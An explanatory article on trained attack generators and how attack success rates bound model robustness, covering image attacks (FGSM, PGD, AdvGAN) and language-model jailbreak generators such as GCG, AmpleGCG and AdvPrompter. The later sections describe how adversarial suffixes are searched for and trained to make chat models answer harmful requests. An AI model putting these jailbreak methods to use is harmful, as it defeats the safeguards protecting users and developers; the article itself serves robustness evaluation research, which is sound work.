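# Trained attack generators and what their success rates show about robustness

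## What attack success measures and which way it bounds robustness

A trained attack generator is a machine-learning model that produces attacks on other machine-learning models. Researchers use these generators to test robustness, which is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. The main result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test items on which the attack worked. An ASR sets an upper limit on the tested model's robustness but does not show how robust the model is. Papers describe this relation in conflicting ways, so it is worth deriving.

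The field began with adversarial examples, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines as inputs designed to force a machine-learning system into errors. Typically, the attacker makes slight changes to the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph until the classifier's label changes. Language models brought two more kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to do something its designer meant it to refuse, such as helping to build a phishing website. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page or email that the model will read on the user's behalf. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) separates the two by whether the attack defeats the intent of the model's designer, as in a jailbreak, or that of the user, as in a prompt injection.

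### The four parts of an attack evaluation

Every attack evaluation fixes a target, a set of goals, a threat model and a judge. Changing any of them changes what the success rate measures.

The target is the model or system under attack. A language model behind a content filter is a different target from the same model without one.

A goal is one test item, such as an image that the attacker tries to get a classifier to misclassify, or an unwanted behaviour that the attacker tries to elicit from a language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the figure counts goals, not attacks. An attacker that fails 499 times on a goal and then succeeds may score a full success on it, depending on how the evaluators combine the attempts.

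The threat model states which inputs the attacker may change, what information about the target it may use, how often it may query the target, and what counts as success. For images, it usually caps how much each pixel may change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, sets one such cap at 8/255 of the pixel range for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. Attacks on language models seldom have such a clear limit, and their threat models depend more on the attacker's access to the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access to the target's parameters, access to its output scores, and access to its final text alone. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, because an attacker with no restrictions could replace the picture of a cat with a picture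 of a dog.

The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. For images, it compares the model's output with the correct label. For language models, the judge is often another model that scores the response for harm. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model attacker called IHO. They count an attempt as a success when the judge's score exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chouldechova and colleagues strictly distinguish such a judge from the true criterion of success, which it approximates with some errors.

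### The inequality

Take a target that always gives the same answer to the same input. For a goal x and an attack a, let s(x, a) be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S(x) be the set of attacks that the threat model allows on x. The worst-case failure rate is

V = E_x[ max over a in S(x) of s(x, a) ],

where E_x is the average over goals. V is the share of goals for which some allowed attack works, whether or not anybody has found it. Robustness is then 1 − V. For image classifiers the usual name is robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the fraction of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation.

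Nobody can compute V directly for a large model. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, given the usual caps on pixel changes. Random testing is a poor substitute. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random cases, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

What evaluators can measure is the record of one particular attacker A, which returns one attack A(x) for each goal:

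ASR(A) = E_x[ s(x, A(x)) ].

The relation to V takes two lines.

s(x, A(x)) ≤ max over a in S(x) of s(x, a) for every goal x, because A(x) is itself one of the allowed attacks.

Averaging over goals gives ASR(A) ≤ V, and therefore 1 − V ≤ 1 − ASR(A).

The derivation does not depend on how A obtained its attacks, whether a person wrote them by hand, a search found them, or a trained generator produced them in one pass. It requires only that the attacks stay within the threat model and that the judge scores them correctly, and these conditions take some work to meet in practice.

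Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state the same relation in terms of loss. The risk measured with any attacker is a lower bound on the true adversarial risk. They call the gap between measured and true risk the model's "obscurity" to that attacker, and it can be very large. One defence for ImageNet classifiers, the High-level Guided Denoiser, kept 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation and 0% under their stronger attack, so the 75% figure, though a correct upper bound on robust accuracy, gave almost no information about it.

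Suppose a test has 100 goals and some allowed attack exists for 70 of them, so the true robustness is 30%, but the evaluators have no way of knowing this. Attacker A succeeds on 40 goals, which shows that V is at least 40% and robustness is at most 60%. Attacker B succeeds on only 35, but 15 of those are goals on which A failed. Together they have broken 55 goals, so V is at least 55% and robustness is at most 45%. A third attacker that breaks only 10 goals, all of them already broken, doesn't change the bound.

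Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attackers goal by goal instead of reporting each attack's average success over the whole dataset. AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, does this by running four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Even so, the "robust accuracy" on the leaderboard is an upper bound. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in the 2020 paper, AutoAttack gave 66.58%, and adding one more attack lowered it to 66.56%.

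Some papers calculate ASR only over the inputs that the target classifies correctly before any attack, so one minus the ASR does not always equal the accuracy under attack. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) defines ASR this way. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 inputs right and an attack flips 45 of those, the ASR is 45/90, or 50%, but the accuracy under attack is 45% because the ten original errors still count.

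### Upper bound or lower bound

| Quantity | What successful attacks give | What proofs that no allowed attack succeeds give |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case failure rate, V | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| Robustness, 1 − V | Upper bound | Lower bound |

The literature on image classifiers mostly agrees that attacks give an upper bound on robustness. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) describes evaluating a neural network either by proving a lower bound on its robustness or by constructing attacks that demonstrate an upper bound. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask for attacks tailored to the defence "to give an upper bound of robustness". *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) states that a sub-optimal attack gives a lower bound on adversarial risk and an upper bound on robust accuracy.

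An attack's success rate gives a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and so an upper bound on its robustness, because each harmful behaviour the attack elicits is a known failure and a better attack could elicit more. If IHO breaks 60% of goals, the target's robustness is at most 40%, and a better attacker could show it to be 10%. Limbach and colleagues state the bound the other way round. They describe robustness research as concerned with "obtaining a lower bound on model robustness", which they explain as identifying all the harmful behaviours that an attack can elicit. An attacker would have to find every one of those behaviours to measure robustness exactly.

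The lower-bound wording may come from defenders, who typically claim when they publish a defence that robustness is at least some level. Attackers then try to refute the claim. A successful attack can show that the claim is false, but a failed attack doesn't prove it true.

### Searching once per goal, or training once

The most direct way to attack a target is to run a new search for every goal. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a well-known attack on language models, searches for a short string of tokens to attach to a harmful request. Nasr and colleagues report that it takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the target at each step, or 256,000 queries for each goal.

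Amortisation replaces the repeated search with a single training run. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general method as learning to predict solutions to similar instances of a recurring problem by exploiting their shared structure. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) applied the idea to image attacks by training a network to alter an image in a way meant to make the target misclassify it. Once trained, the network attacks a new image in one forward pass, without computing gradients or needing further access to the target.

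Whether training pays depends on the number of goals. Let T be the cost of training, c the cost of searching on one goal, and g the cost of running the generator on one goal. Searching on n goals costs nc, and the generator costs T + ng. The two are equal when

n = T / (c − g),

the training cost divided by the saving per goal. Suppose training takes 10 million queries to the target and the trained generator then spends 512 queries on each goal. Against a search costing 256,000 queries, the saving is 255,488 per goal and the generator is ahead from the 40th goal on. Against a cheap search of 600 queries the saving shrinks to 88, and break-even moves out to about 114,000 goals. (Queries are a rough currency, since a query that only scores a candidate costs less than one that generates a full response, and the generator's own computation needs counting too.) The formula compares costs alone.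 It assumes that the evaluator would be equally content with either attacker's results, although a generator may well miss attacks that a search on the individual goal would find.

An evaluator can reuse a trained generator across goals, targets or attempts, and each kind of reuse needs its own evidence. Reuse across goals requires the generator to work on goals absent from its training set, so it should be tested on held-out goals. Reuse across targets requires it to work, without retraining, on models it never trained against. Limbach and colleagues list these as separate properties, called cross-scenario and cross-model transferability. Reuse across attempts means drawing many different attacks on the same goal from one generator, which is possible if the generator samples its output but not if it maps each image to a single fixed alteration.

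### Repeated attempts and targets that answer at random

Language models usually choose their words by sampling, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. Evaluators therefore often report ASR at k, the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), plain "ASR" means ASR at 1, and randomness can come from the attacker's choice of prompt, the target's response or the judge.

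If each attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that when p = 1%, this chance reaches 98% at 392 attempts. They chose 392 because of a published comparison in which a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same model. Generation Exploitation had 392 sampled responses per goal and GCG had one, so the two figures measured different things. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting. The ASR at 50 was 83%. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods.

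ASR at 1 does not determine ASR at k. If each of 100 goals has a 20% chance of success per attempt, the expected ASR is 20% at one attempt and 89% at ten. If 20 of the goals always succeed and 80 never do, it is 20% at both. A record of individual attempts is therefore more useful than any single rate, and an evaluator can use it to calculate ASR at smaller values of k. If one of ten logged attempts on a goal succeeded, a random five of the ten include that success half the time, so the goal contributes 0.5 to the ASR at 5. Limbach and colleagues use this calculation to report ASR at smaller budgets from larger runs.

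Some papers count a goal as broken after one success, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires all k attempts to succeed, so its success rate measures how reliable an attack is. That rate falls as k grows, towards the share of goals on which the attack never fails.

For a target that answers at random the worst case also needs a number of attempts attached to it. Let q(x) be the highest success probability that any single allowed attack has on goal x. With independent responses, an attacker limited to k attempts can do no better than repeat that attack, so the worst-case failure rate at k is

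V_k = E_x[ 1 − (1 − q(x))^k ].

If q is 1% on every goal, V_1 is 1% and V_392 is 98% for the same target and attack. As the number of attempts k grows, V_k approaches the share of goals on which success has a nonzero probability. That share is close to 100% for a language model that samples from its full vocabulary, because every possible response then has some probability.

The inequality still holds when both quantities allow the same number of attempts, so ASR at k is a lower bound on V_k. For example, an ASR at 512 of 60% shows that V_512 is at least 60%. For a single attempt, it guarantees only that V_1 is at least 60%/512, or roughly 0.12%, because k attempts can succeed at most k times as often as the best single attempt.

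## One-pass attack generators for image classifiers

One-pass generators replace searches that rely on the target's gradients. For an image x with correct label y, the loss L(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the output of the target f moves away from y. The gradient of this loss gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes, so an attacker can use it to choose which way to change each pixel. Computing the gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get an output, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the pixels.

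### The searches that generators replace

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(f(x), y)).

FGSM moves every pixel up or down by the full allowance ε, using one forward and one backward pass. This would be the best possible move if the loss were linear across the allowed region. Deep networks are far from linear, and *GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason FGSM's attacks are weaker than they could be.

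Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

δ_(t+1) = Π( δ_t + α · sign(∇_x L(f(x + δ_t), y)) ).

Here δ_t is the change to the image after t steps, starting from a random point, and Π moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. T steps require T forward and T backward passes. The extra passes make the attack considerably stronger. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Its accuracy was 12.05% under FGSM and 0% under 20-step PGD.

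### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer moved the search into the weights of a second network. They trained one generator g for each wrong label t that they wanted the target to output. A training step runs as follows:

1. The target, with its weights frozen, reads the image x and returns a score for each label.
2. The generator reads x and outputs an altered image g(x).
3. The target reads g(x) and returns a second set of scores.
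4. The loss measures how far g(x) is from x and how far the second set of scores is from the desired one. Its gradient passes back through the frozen target to the generator, and only the generator's weights change.

With d for the distance between two images or two sets of scores, the loss for one image is

β · d(g(x), x) + d(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)).

The first part keeps the altered image close to the original, and the second changes the label. The function r computes the desired scores by setting the wrong label's score to 1.5 times the highest original score, then rescaling all the scores to sum to one. Suppose the target gives a handwritten 3 scores of 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the attacker wants "7". The desired scores are then 0.33 for "3", 0.17 for "8" and 0.5 for "7". The other labels keep their order, which should require a smaller change to the image than forcing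 all the score onto "7". Training needs no correct labels because r computes the desired scores from the target's outputs.

The target was a classifier with 98.6% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Averaged over the ten wrong labels, the best of three generator designs succeeded on 69.1% of images with β at 0.010 and on 95.9% with β at 0.001. Lowering β also made the digits less faithful to the originals. The loss penalizes distance from the original image but doesn't limit it, so some of the successful images may exceed a fixed limit such as 8/255 per pixel. The success rates therefore do not bound robustness under such a limit.

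Baluja and Fischer also attacked Inception ResNet v2, then a leading classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose four wrong labels as targets and tested each generator on 1,000 images. Generators that rebuilt the whole picture succeeded on 56.6% to 92.1% of the images. Generators that produced only a change to add to the picture succeeded on 43.2% to 85.6% when the target was binoculars, soccer ball or zebra, but when it was volcano, the two designs of this type succeeded on 0.2% and 0.0% because the generators had failed to train. The classifier was still vulnerable to attacks aimed at "volcano", since the generators that rebuilt the picture succeeded on 87% to 91% of images with that target.

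### AdvGAN

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) added a third network, a discriminator. The paper's method, AdvGAN, borrows it from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each network's training signal comes from the other's errors.

In AdvGAN the generator G reads an image x and outputs a change G(x), which the attacker adds to the image. The sum x + G(x) goes to the frozen target and to the discriminator D. The generator's loss has three terms:

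L = L_adv + w1 · L_GAN + w2 · L_size,

where w1 and w2 are weights that the attacker sets.

The adversarial term L_adv is the target classifier's loss measured against the chosen wrong label, so it falls as the classifier's output moves towards that label. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a version that stops falling once the wrong label has the highest score, so training does not keep strengthening attacks that already work.

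The realism term is

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))],

where D returns the probability that an image is real. The discriminator's training pushes this quantity up and the generator's pushes it down, which favours altered images that resemble real ones.

The size term is E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c)], where ‖G(x)‖ is the overall size of the change. It adds no penalty until the size exceeds c. A plain distance penalty, like the one in Adversarial Transformation Networks, pushes every change towards zero, even those already acceptably small.

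An experiment on MNIST suggests how much each term contributes to success. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the adversarial term with a plain distance penalty succeeded on 86.2% of goals. Replacing the penalty with the size term raised this to 91.1%, and adding the realism term raised it to 98.3%. It is unclear why realism should help, since success depends only on the target's label. Xiao and colleagues give one figure per version, so part of the difference could be variation between training runs.

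On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, AdvGAN achieved 99.3% of its goals against a Wide ResNet classifier. With a limit of 0.01, it succeeded every time against Inception v3 on 100 ImageNet-style photographs. Like the 2017 results, these figures are now mainly of historical interest because the targets had no defences.

One result did involve a classifier trained to resist attacks, which was the target of a public MNIST challenge. AdvGAN lowered the classifier's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD and 91.69% for a slower optimisation attack. A trained generator can therefore give a tighter upper bound on accuracy under attack than a separate search for each image, at least when the searches use the settings tested there.

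AdvGAN made 1,000 attacks in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for the optimisation attack. These times exclude training the generator.

Training an attack generator normally requires the target's gradients. For targets whose outputs are all an attacker can observe, Xiao and colleagues trained a copy on those outputs and trained the generator against the copy. When they trained the copy once, on ordinary images, only 10.3% of the resulting attacks worked on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The copy had not been trained on altered images, so its outputs on them could be quite different from the target's. Success rose to 78.5% when they alternated between updating the generator and retraining the copy on the target's responses to the generator's latest attacks.

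### Choosing the wrong label

Each Adversarial Transformation Network is trained to produce one wrong label, so an attacker needs ten of them to cover every label in a ten-class problem. GAP++, by Mao and colleagues, needs only one generator because it takes the desired label as a second input. For attacks that accept any wrong label, they set that input to a vector of zeros and train the generator to make the classifier output the label to which it had assigned the lowest probability.

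GAP++ also enforces the size limit by multiplying the generator's output by min(1, ε/‖Δx‖), where Δx is the proposed change and ε is the limit. This scales any larger change down to ε. A penalty in the training loss cannot guarantee that changes to new images stay within the limit.

At ε = 0.05, GAP++ left three undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers with 33.7% to 44.3% accuracy, while FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, left them with 87.2% to 88.3%. That FGSM baseline looks too weak. Dong and colleagues used FGSM to reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 12.05% at ε = 8/255 (about 0.03), which is a tighter limit if both papers scale pixels from 0 to 1. The two papers tested different classifiers, but the difference is hardly enough to explain a gap of 75 points, so this comparison with FGSM is poor evidence that GAP++ is the stronger attack.

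On MNIST with ε at 0.2, GAP++ made the classifier output the chosen label on 11.6% to 13.3% of images. Earlier generators, each trained for a single label, succeeded on 11.5% to 12.5%. One GAP++ network could therefore replace five of the earlier generators, but the success rates were low for both designs.

### Sampling many attacks on one image

The generators described so far give one fixed output for each set of inputs. Dong and colleagues built generators that output a distribution over changes to an image, from which an evaluator can draw as many attacks as needed. They designed these generators for a defence called adversarial distributional training, in which a classifier trains on attacks drawn from such distributions, in the hope that it will learn more from varied attacks than from repeated use of one attack.

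In the simplest version each change has the form

δ = ε · tanh(u), with u drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so every sample stays within the limit ε. The method looks for the μ and σ that maximise the target's expected loss plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Without the bonus, the best distribution would collapse onto the single change with the highest loss, because an average over several changes can never exceed that loss.

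Fitting μ and σ separately for each image, with five samples per step, takes about five times as much computation as PGD with the same number of steps. The amortised form instead trains a network that takes the image as input and outputs μ and σ. Another version also feeds random noise into the network and uses the output as the change to the image, which removes the restriction to a transformed normal distribution. Both are quicker to train with, but their attacks left an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 9% to 10% accuracy, while 20-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%.

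### Generating whole images

The generator in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) creates a complete picture from random noise and an intended label, such as "4", instead of altering an existing image. The attack works if people see a 4 and the target classifier predicts a different label.

They started with a GAN already trained to produce realistic pictures, then trained it further with an extra term that rewards the generator when the target classifier makes an error. Adding this term to a GAN trained from scratch worked badly because the realism and attack gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a trained GAN reduced this conflict. They also applied the attack term on only a random share of training steps, so that it would not overwhelm the realism objective.

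Because there is no original image, a generated picture has no known correct label, and an attack could count as a success only because the generator drew a 9 when asked for a 4. Dunn and colleagues therefore paid workers to label the pictures. The main target was an MNIST classifier with a certificate, which is a proof that for 94.2% of test images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could alter the label. When this classifier got a generated picture wrong, the workers agreed with the intended label 80% of the time.

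This result is consistent with the certificate. The researchers picked ten generated digits for their likeness to the training set, and each still differed from every training image by at least 0.838 in some pixel, far outside the certified range. The 80% is a share of generated pictures that the researchers had already narrowed to those the target misclassified, so its denominator depends on the attacker. It is therefore neither a worst-case failure rate for a fixed test set nor a bound on one. The experiment does prove that the classifier fails on many recognisable digits that its certificate doesn't cover.

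The reported speed-up of 400 to 2,000 times is based on the number of network passes. An earlier method searched for a suitable noise input to a fixed GAN over 100 to 500 iterations. Each iteration took four passes, one forward and one backward through each of the GAN and the classifier, for a total of 400 to 2,000. The trained generator needs one forward pass. The comparison leaves out the generator's training and treats all passes as requiring equal computation.

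### Predicting the gradient

A more recent approach amortises only the costly part of FGSM. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, keep the FGSM formula but replace the true gradient with an estimate

ĝ = A·h + b,

where h is the target's internal state partway through the forward pass. Linear regression fits A and b on examples for which the researchers have computed the true gradient. After that, an attack needs no backward pass, and the forward pass can stop at the layer that supplies h.

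The method was tested on language models, not image classifiers. The attack changes the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model converts its input text into. Embeddings can vary continuously, like pixels. The resulting attacks do not correspond to text that a user could type. The test used requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and included only those that failed to get a harmful response without an attack. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model with public weights.

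| Attack | Success rate | Attacks per second | Successful attacks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, true gradient | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
| FGSM, predicted gradient | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.11 |
| Ten-step PGD, true gradient | 35.6% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Ten-step PGD, predicted gradient | 3.9% | 6.3 | 0.25 |

Predicting the gradient raised FGSM's successful attacks per second from 0.65 to 4.11, but cut its success rate by almost half. Prediction worked less well for PGD. With the true gradient, ten steps of PGD had nearly three times FGSM's success rate, but with predicted gradients, ten steps did no better than one. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the prediction errors compound from step to step.

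A faster attack does not necessarily give a tighter bound on robustness, because the bound depends only on the share of goals broken. On these prompts, FGSM with the true gradient gives an upper bound of 87.4%. FGSM with the predicted gradient is almost twelve times as fast but gives a looser bound of 93.2%. PGD with the true gradient has the lowest throughput in the table and gives by far the tightest bound, 64.4%. Running predicted FGSM again would not tighten its bound, since it computes the same change for the same prompt every time.

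The predicted gradient saves little time in a test of ordinary size. At the speeds in the table, making attacks for 300 prompts takes 59 seconds with the true gradient and 5 seconds with the predicted one, and the evaluator must still generate and judge the target's responses. Fitting the predictor also takes time. In a related experiment on another model, Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the predictor saved that much time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks. Throughput is the better measure for someone who wants many successful attacks, for example as training data, regardless of which goals they come from.

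The drop in success rate also varies between test sets. On 50 prompts per model from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, the success rate of predicted-gradient FGSM fell from 6% to 0% on both Qwen3-4B and Llama 2 7B, and from 22% to 4% on Qwen2.5-3B.

Predicted gradients did much less harm when the attack still used the true loss to choose between candidates. Ciosek and colleagues also tested them in GCG, the token search that attacks language models with a suffix. GCG uses the gradient only to propose replacement tokens, then runs forward passes through the target model to find which proposal works best. On HarmBench, the success rate against Qwen2.5-3B was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with true ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Predicted gradients roughly doubled the number of successful attacks per second, a smaller gain than for FGSM because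 the search still spends much of its time checking proposals.

### What a generator can adjust at test time

After training, a one-pass generator's weights are fixed, so its output can vary only with its inputs. In most designs, the image is an input, so the generator can adapt its attack to the image, but training doesn't ensure that it will. Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet generators that output only a perturbation to add to the image produced nearly the same pattern for every image. A label input lets the evaluator choose which wrong class to target, and a noise input lets the evaluator generate another attack on the same image. The evaluator can also scale the perturbation down to meet a tighter size limit, but a pattern learned under a looser limit may not be the best one for the tighter limit.

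A generator makes a single pass on every image, receives no feedback on how the target responds, and stops whether or not the attack has worked. PGD, by contrast, computes a new gradient after every step, so it can correct a poor step, and an evaluator can run it for more steps on a difficult image.

An evaluator can make up for some of this by trying several labels or noise samples and checking each result against the target. Baluja and Fischer ran all ten of their MNIST generators on 1,000 digits. The generators succeeded on 82.5% of the images on average, but all ten succeeded on only 283, so different generators often failed on different images. Trying several would fool the target on more images than relying on one. It would also be a small search, because each candidate requires one pass through the generator and another through the target.

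A generator usually has to be retrained for a new target classifier. One MNIST generator succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier it was trained to attack, but on only 15.7% against a classifier with the same architecture and different starting weights. Against three classifiers with other architectures, its success rate was between 7.7% and 28.9%. A generator trained against three classifiers at once did better, with success rates of 34.7% and 64.1% against two classifiers it had not trained against, but these were still below its rates against the three it had. Dong and colleagues retrained their amortised generators for each classifier when using them as attackers.

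## One-pass prompt generators for language models

A generator for image attacks learns from a gradient that passes back through the target to the generator's weights. Language models, however, read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary and can't be changed by small amounts. A generator that writes a prompt has to pick particular tokens, and the gradient does not pass through that choice. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) add in *AdvPrompter* that gradient-based training through token-by-token generation is unstable.

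The target makes the same kind of choice when it answers, usually by sampling, so a score for the finished answer has no gradient with respect to the prompt. Many commercial systems also put filters around the model, and outsiders see only the final text.

Judging success is also harder than comparing labels. Early studies often just searched the answer for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the phrases on a list that included "I'm sorry" and "illegal". Under this rule, an empty reply is a success. Paulus and colleagues found errors in both directions. One response opened with "I'm sorry" and went on to give harmful details, but counted as a failure. Another counted as a success although the attack had turned the request into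 a harmless one.

### GCG, the search for a single goal

The usual baseline is GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It leaves the harmful request x unchanged and appends a 20-token suffix q. The loss is −log p(y | x, q), where p is the target model's probability of beginning its response with y, an affirmative opening that repeats the request. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list 256 promising replacements for each suffix token. The gradient predicts only roughly how replacing a whole token will change the loss, so GCG draws 512 single-token changes at random from these lists, measures the loss of each with a forward pass, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. After 500 steps per goal, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 goals against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 56 of 100 against Llama 2 7B Chat.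 The goals came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests released with the method.

GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many goals by minimising the sum of their losses. A single suffix fitted to 25 goals succeeded on 84% of 100 held-out goals against Llama 2, compared with 56% for separate searches. This suggests that 500 steps of GCG often miss a working attack on an individual goal. A shared suffix is a simple form of amortisation, since it can be reused on new goals without further search. A trained generator can also write a different suffix for each goal.

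### AmpleGCG

GCG returns only the suffix with the lowest loss, but a low loss does not reliably indicate success. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) examined low-loss suffixes that failed. The target model gave high probability to most of the affirmative opening but not to its first token, so it started with a refusal and kept refusing. Liao and Sun therefore tested every suffix the search had tried. On 30 goals, this raised the success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat from 20% to 77%, and each goal the attack achieved had more than 12,000 working suffixes on average.

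Liao and Sun used these suffixes to train a generator. They ran the search on 445 AdvBench requests and kept the 318 with working suffixes for both Llama 2 and Vicuna-7B. They judged success using both a list of refusal phrases and a model that scores harm. The training set contains 200 successful suffixes for each request, according to the follow-up paper *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024).

Liao and Sun fine-tuned the plain version of Llama 2 7B to reproduce one of the recorded suffixes when given the request. They did not use the target model at this stage. For a new request, the generator writes 200 suffixes in about four seconds, using a decoding method that penalises suffixes for resembling each other, and the evaluator then tries them all. The table gives results on 100 new goals against Llama 2 7B Chat.

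| Attacker | Suffixes tried per goal | Success rate | Time for all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, separate searches, all candidates | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one shared suffix | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, many shared suffixes | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% | 35 minutes |

The contrast between 1% and 99% exaggerates the generator's advantage. Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 goals because separate searches had already failed on them, so those searches could not have scored above 44%. The shared suffixes are a fairer comparison, reaching 94% to AmpleGCG's 99% when each method had 257 attempts. The times in the table also leave out the time needed to make the training set. At 122 hours per 100 goals, searching on its 445 requests would take about 540 hours, whereas the shared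 suffixes took six hours in total.

AmpleGCG succeeded on 96% of the 56 hard goals with 100 suffixes and on all of them with 1,000, although it was trained only on goals where the search had succeeded. None of its suffixes were among the search's 192,000 candidates. A generator that imitates a search can therefore find failures that the search missed.

Liao and Sun trained another version on suffixes from four open models and tested it on OpenAI's models of the time. Its success rate was 99% on a 2024 version of GPT-3.5 but at most 12% on GPT-4, even with 400 attempts per goal.

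### AdvPrompter

AmpleGCG's training can't begin until a long search has finished. Paulus and colleagues instead alternate between short searches and training, and the generator itself guides the searches. For a request x, a suffix q and an affirmative opening y, they want a low value of

L(x, q, y) = −Σ_t (1/t) · log p_M(y_t | x, q, y_<t) − λ · Σ_t log p_0(q_t | x, q_<t).

The first sum measures how unlikely the target M is to produce the opening, where y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it, and p_M is the target's probability. The weight 1/t makes the first token count most, which addresses the kind of failure Liao and Sun found. The second sum penalises suffixes that do not read like natural text, using p_0, the probability under an ordinary language model. GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, which a filter can detect by its low probability. The constant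 λ sets the balance between the two sums.

Training repeats these steps:

1. For a training request, the generator proposes 48 candidates for the next token of the suffix.
2. The algorithm computes L for each candidate from the target's output probabilities.
3. It keeps four partial suffixes, favouring those with a low L, and extends them in the same way up to 30 tokens.
4. It stores the best finished suffix and fine-tunes the generator on a sample of the stored suffixes.

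As the generator improves, it proposes better candidates, so the next search finds better suffixes to train on. The method needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients, so it cannot train directly against a service that returns only text. Paulus and colleagues also tried training the generator by reinforcement learning, but the results were unsatisfactory.

Paulus and colleagues trained their generator on 60% of AdvBench and held out 20% for testing. A single suffix from the generator was usually weaker than one from a separate GCG search. On the training goals, one attempt succeeded 57% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 99% and 24% for GCG. Ten attempts raised the generator's rates to 93% and 18%. Because so few attacks on Llama 2 succeeded, Paulus and colleagues first fine-tuned the generator on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B.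 Its ten-attempt rate against Llama 2 then rose to 48% on training goals and 46% on held-out ones.

Ten attempts take little time, since the generator writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while the searches take at least 20 minutes. Training took about 16 hours on two GPUs. If the searches run on the same hardware, then by the break-even formula from the first section, the generator takes less total time, including training, from about the 49th goal. A trained generator can also speed up a search. When Paulus and colleagues used theirs to propose candidates for AutoDAN, a per-goal search for readable suffixes, AutoDAN ran about ten times as fast with a similar or better success rate.

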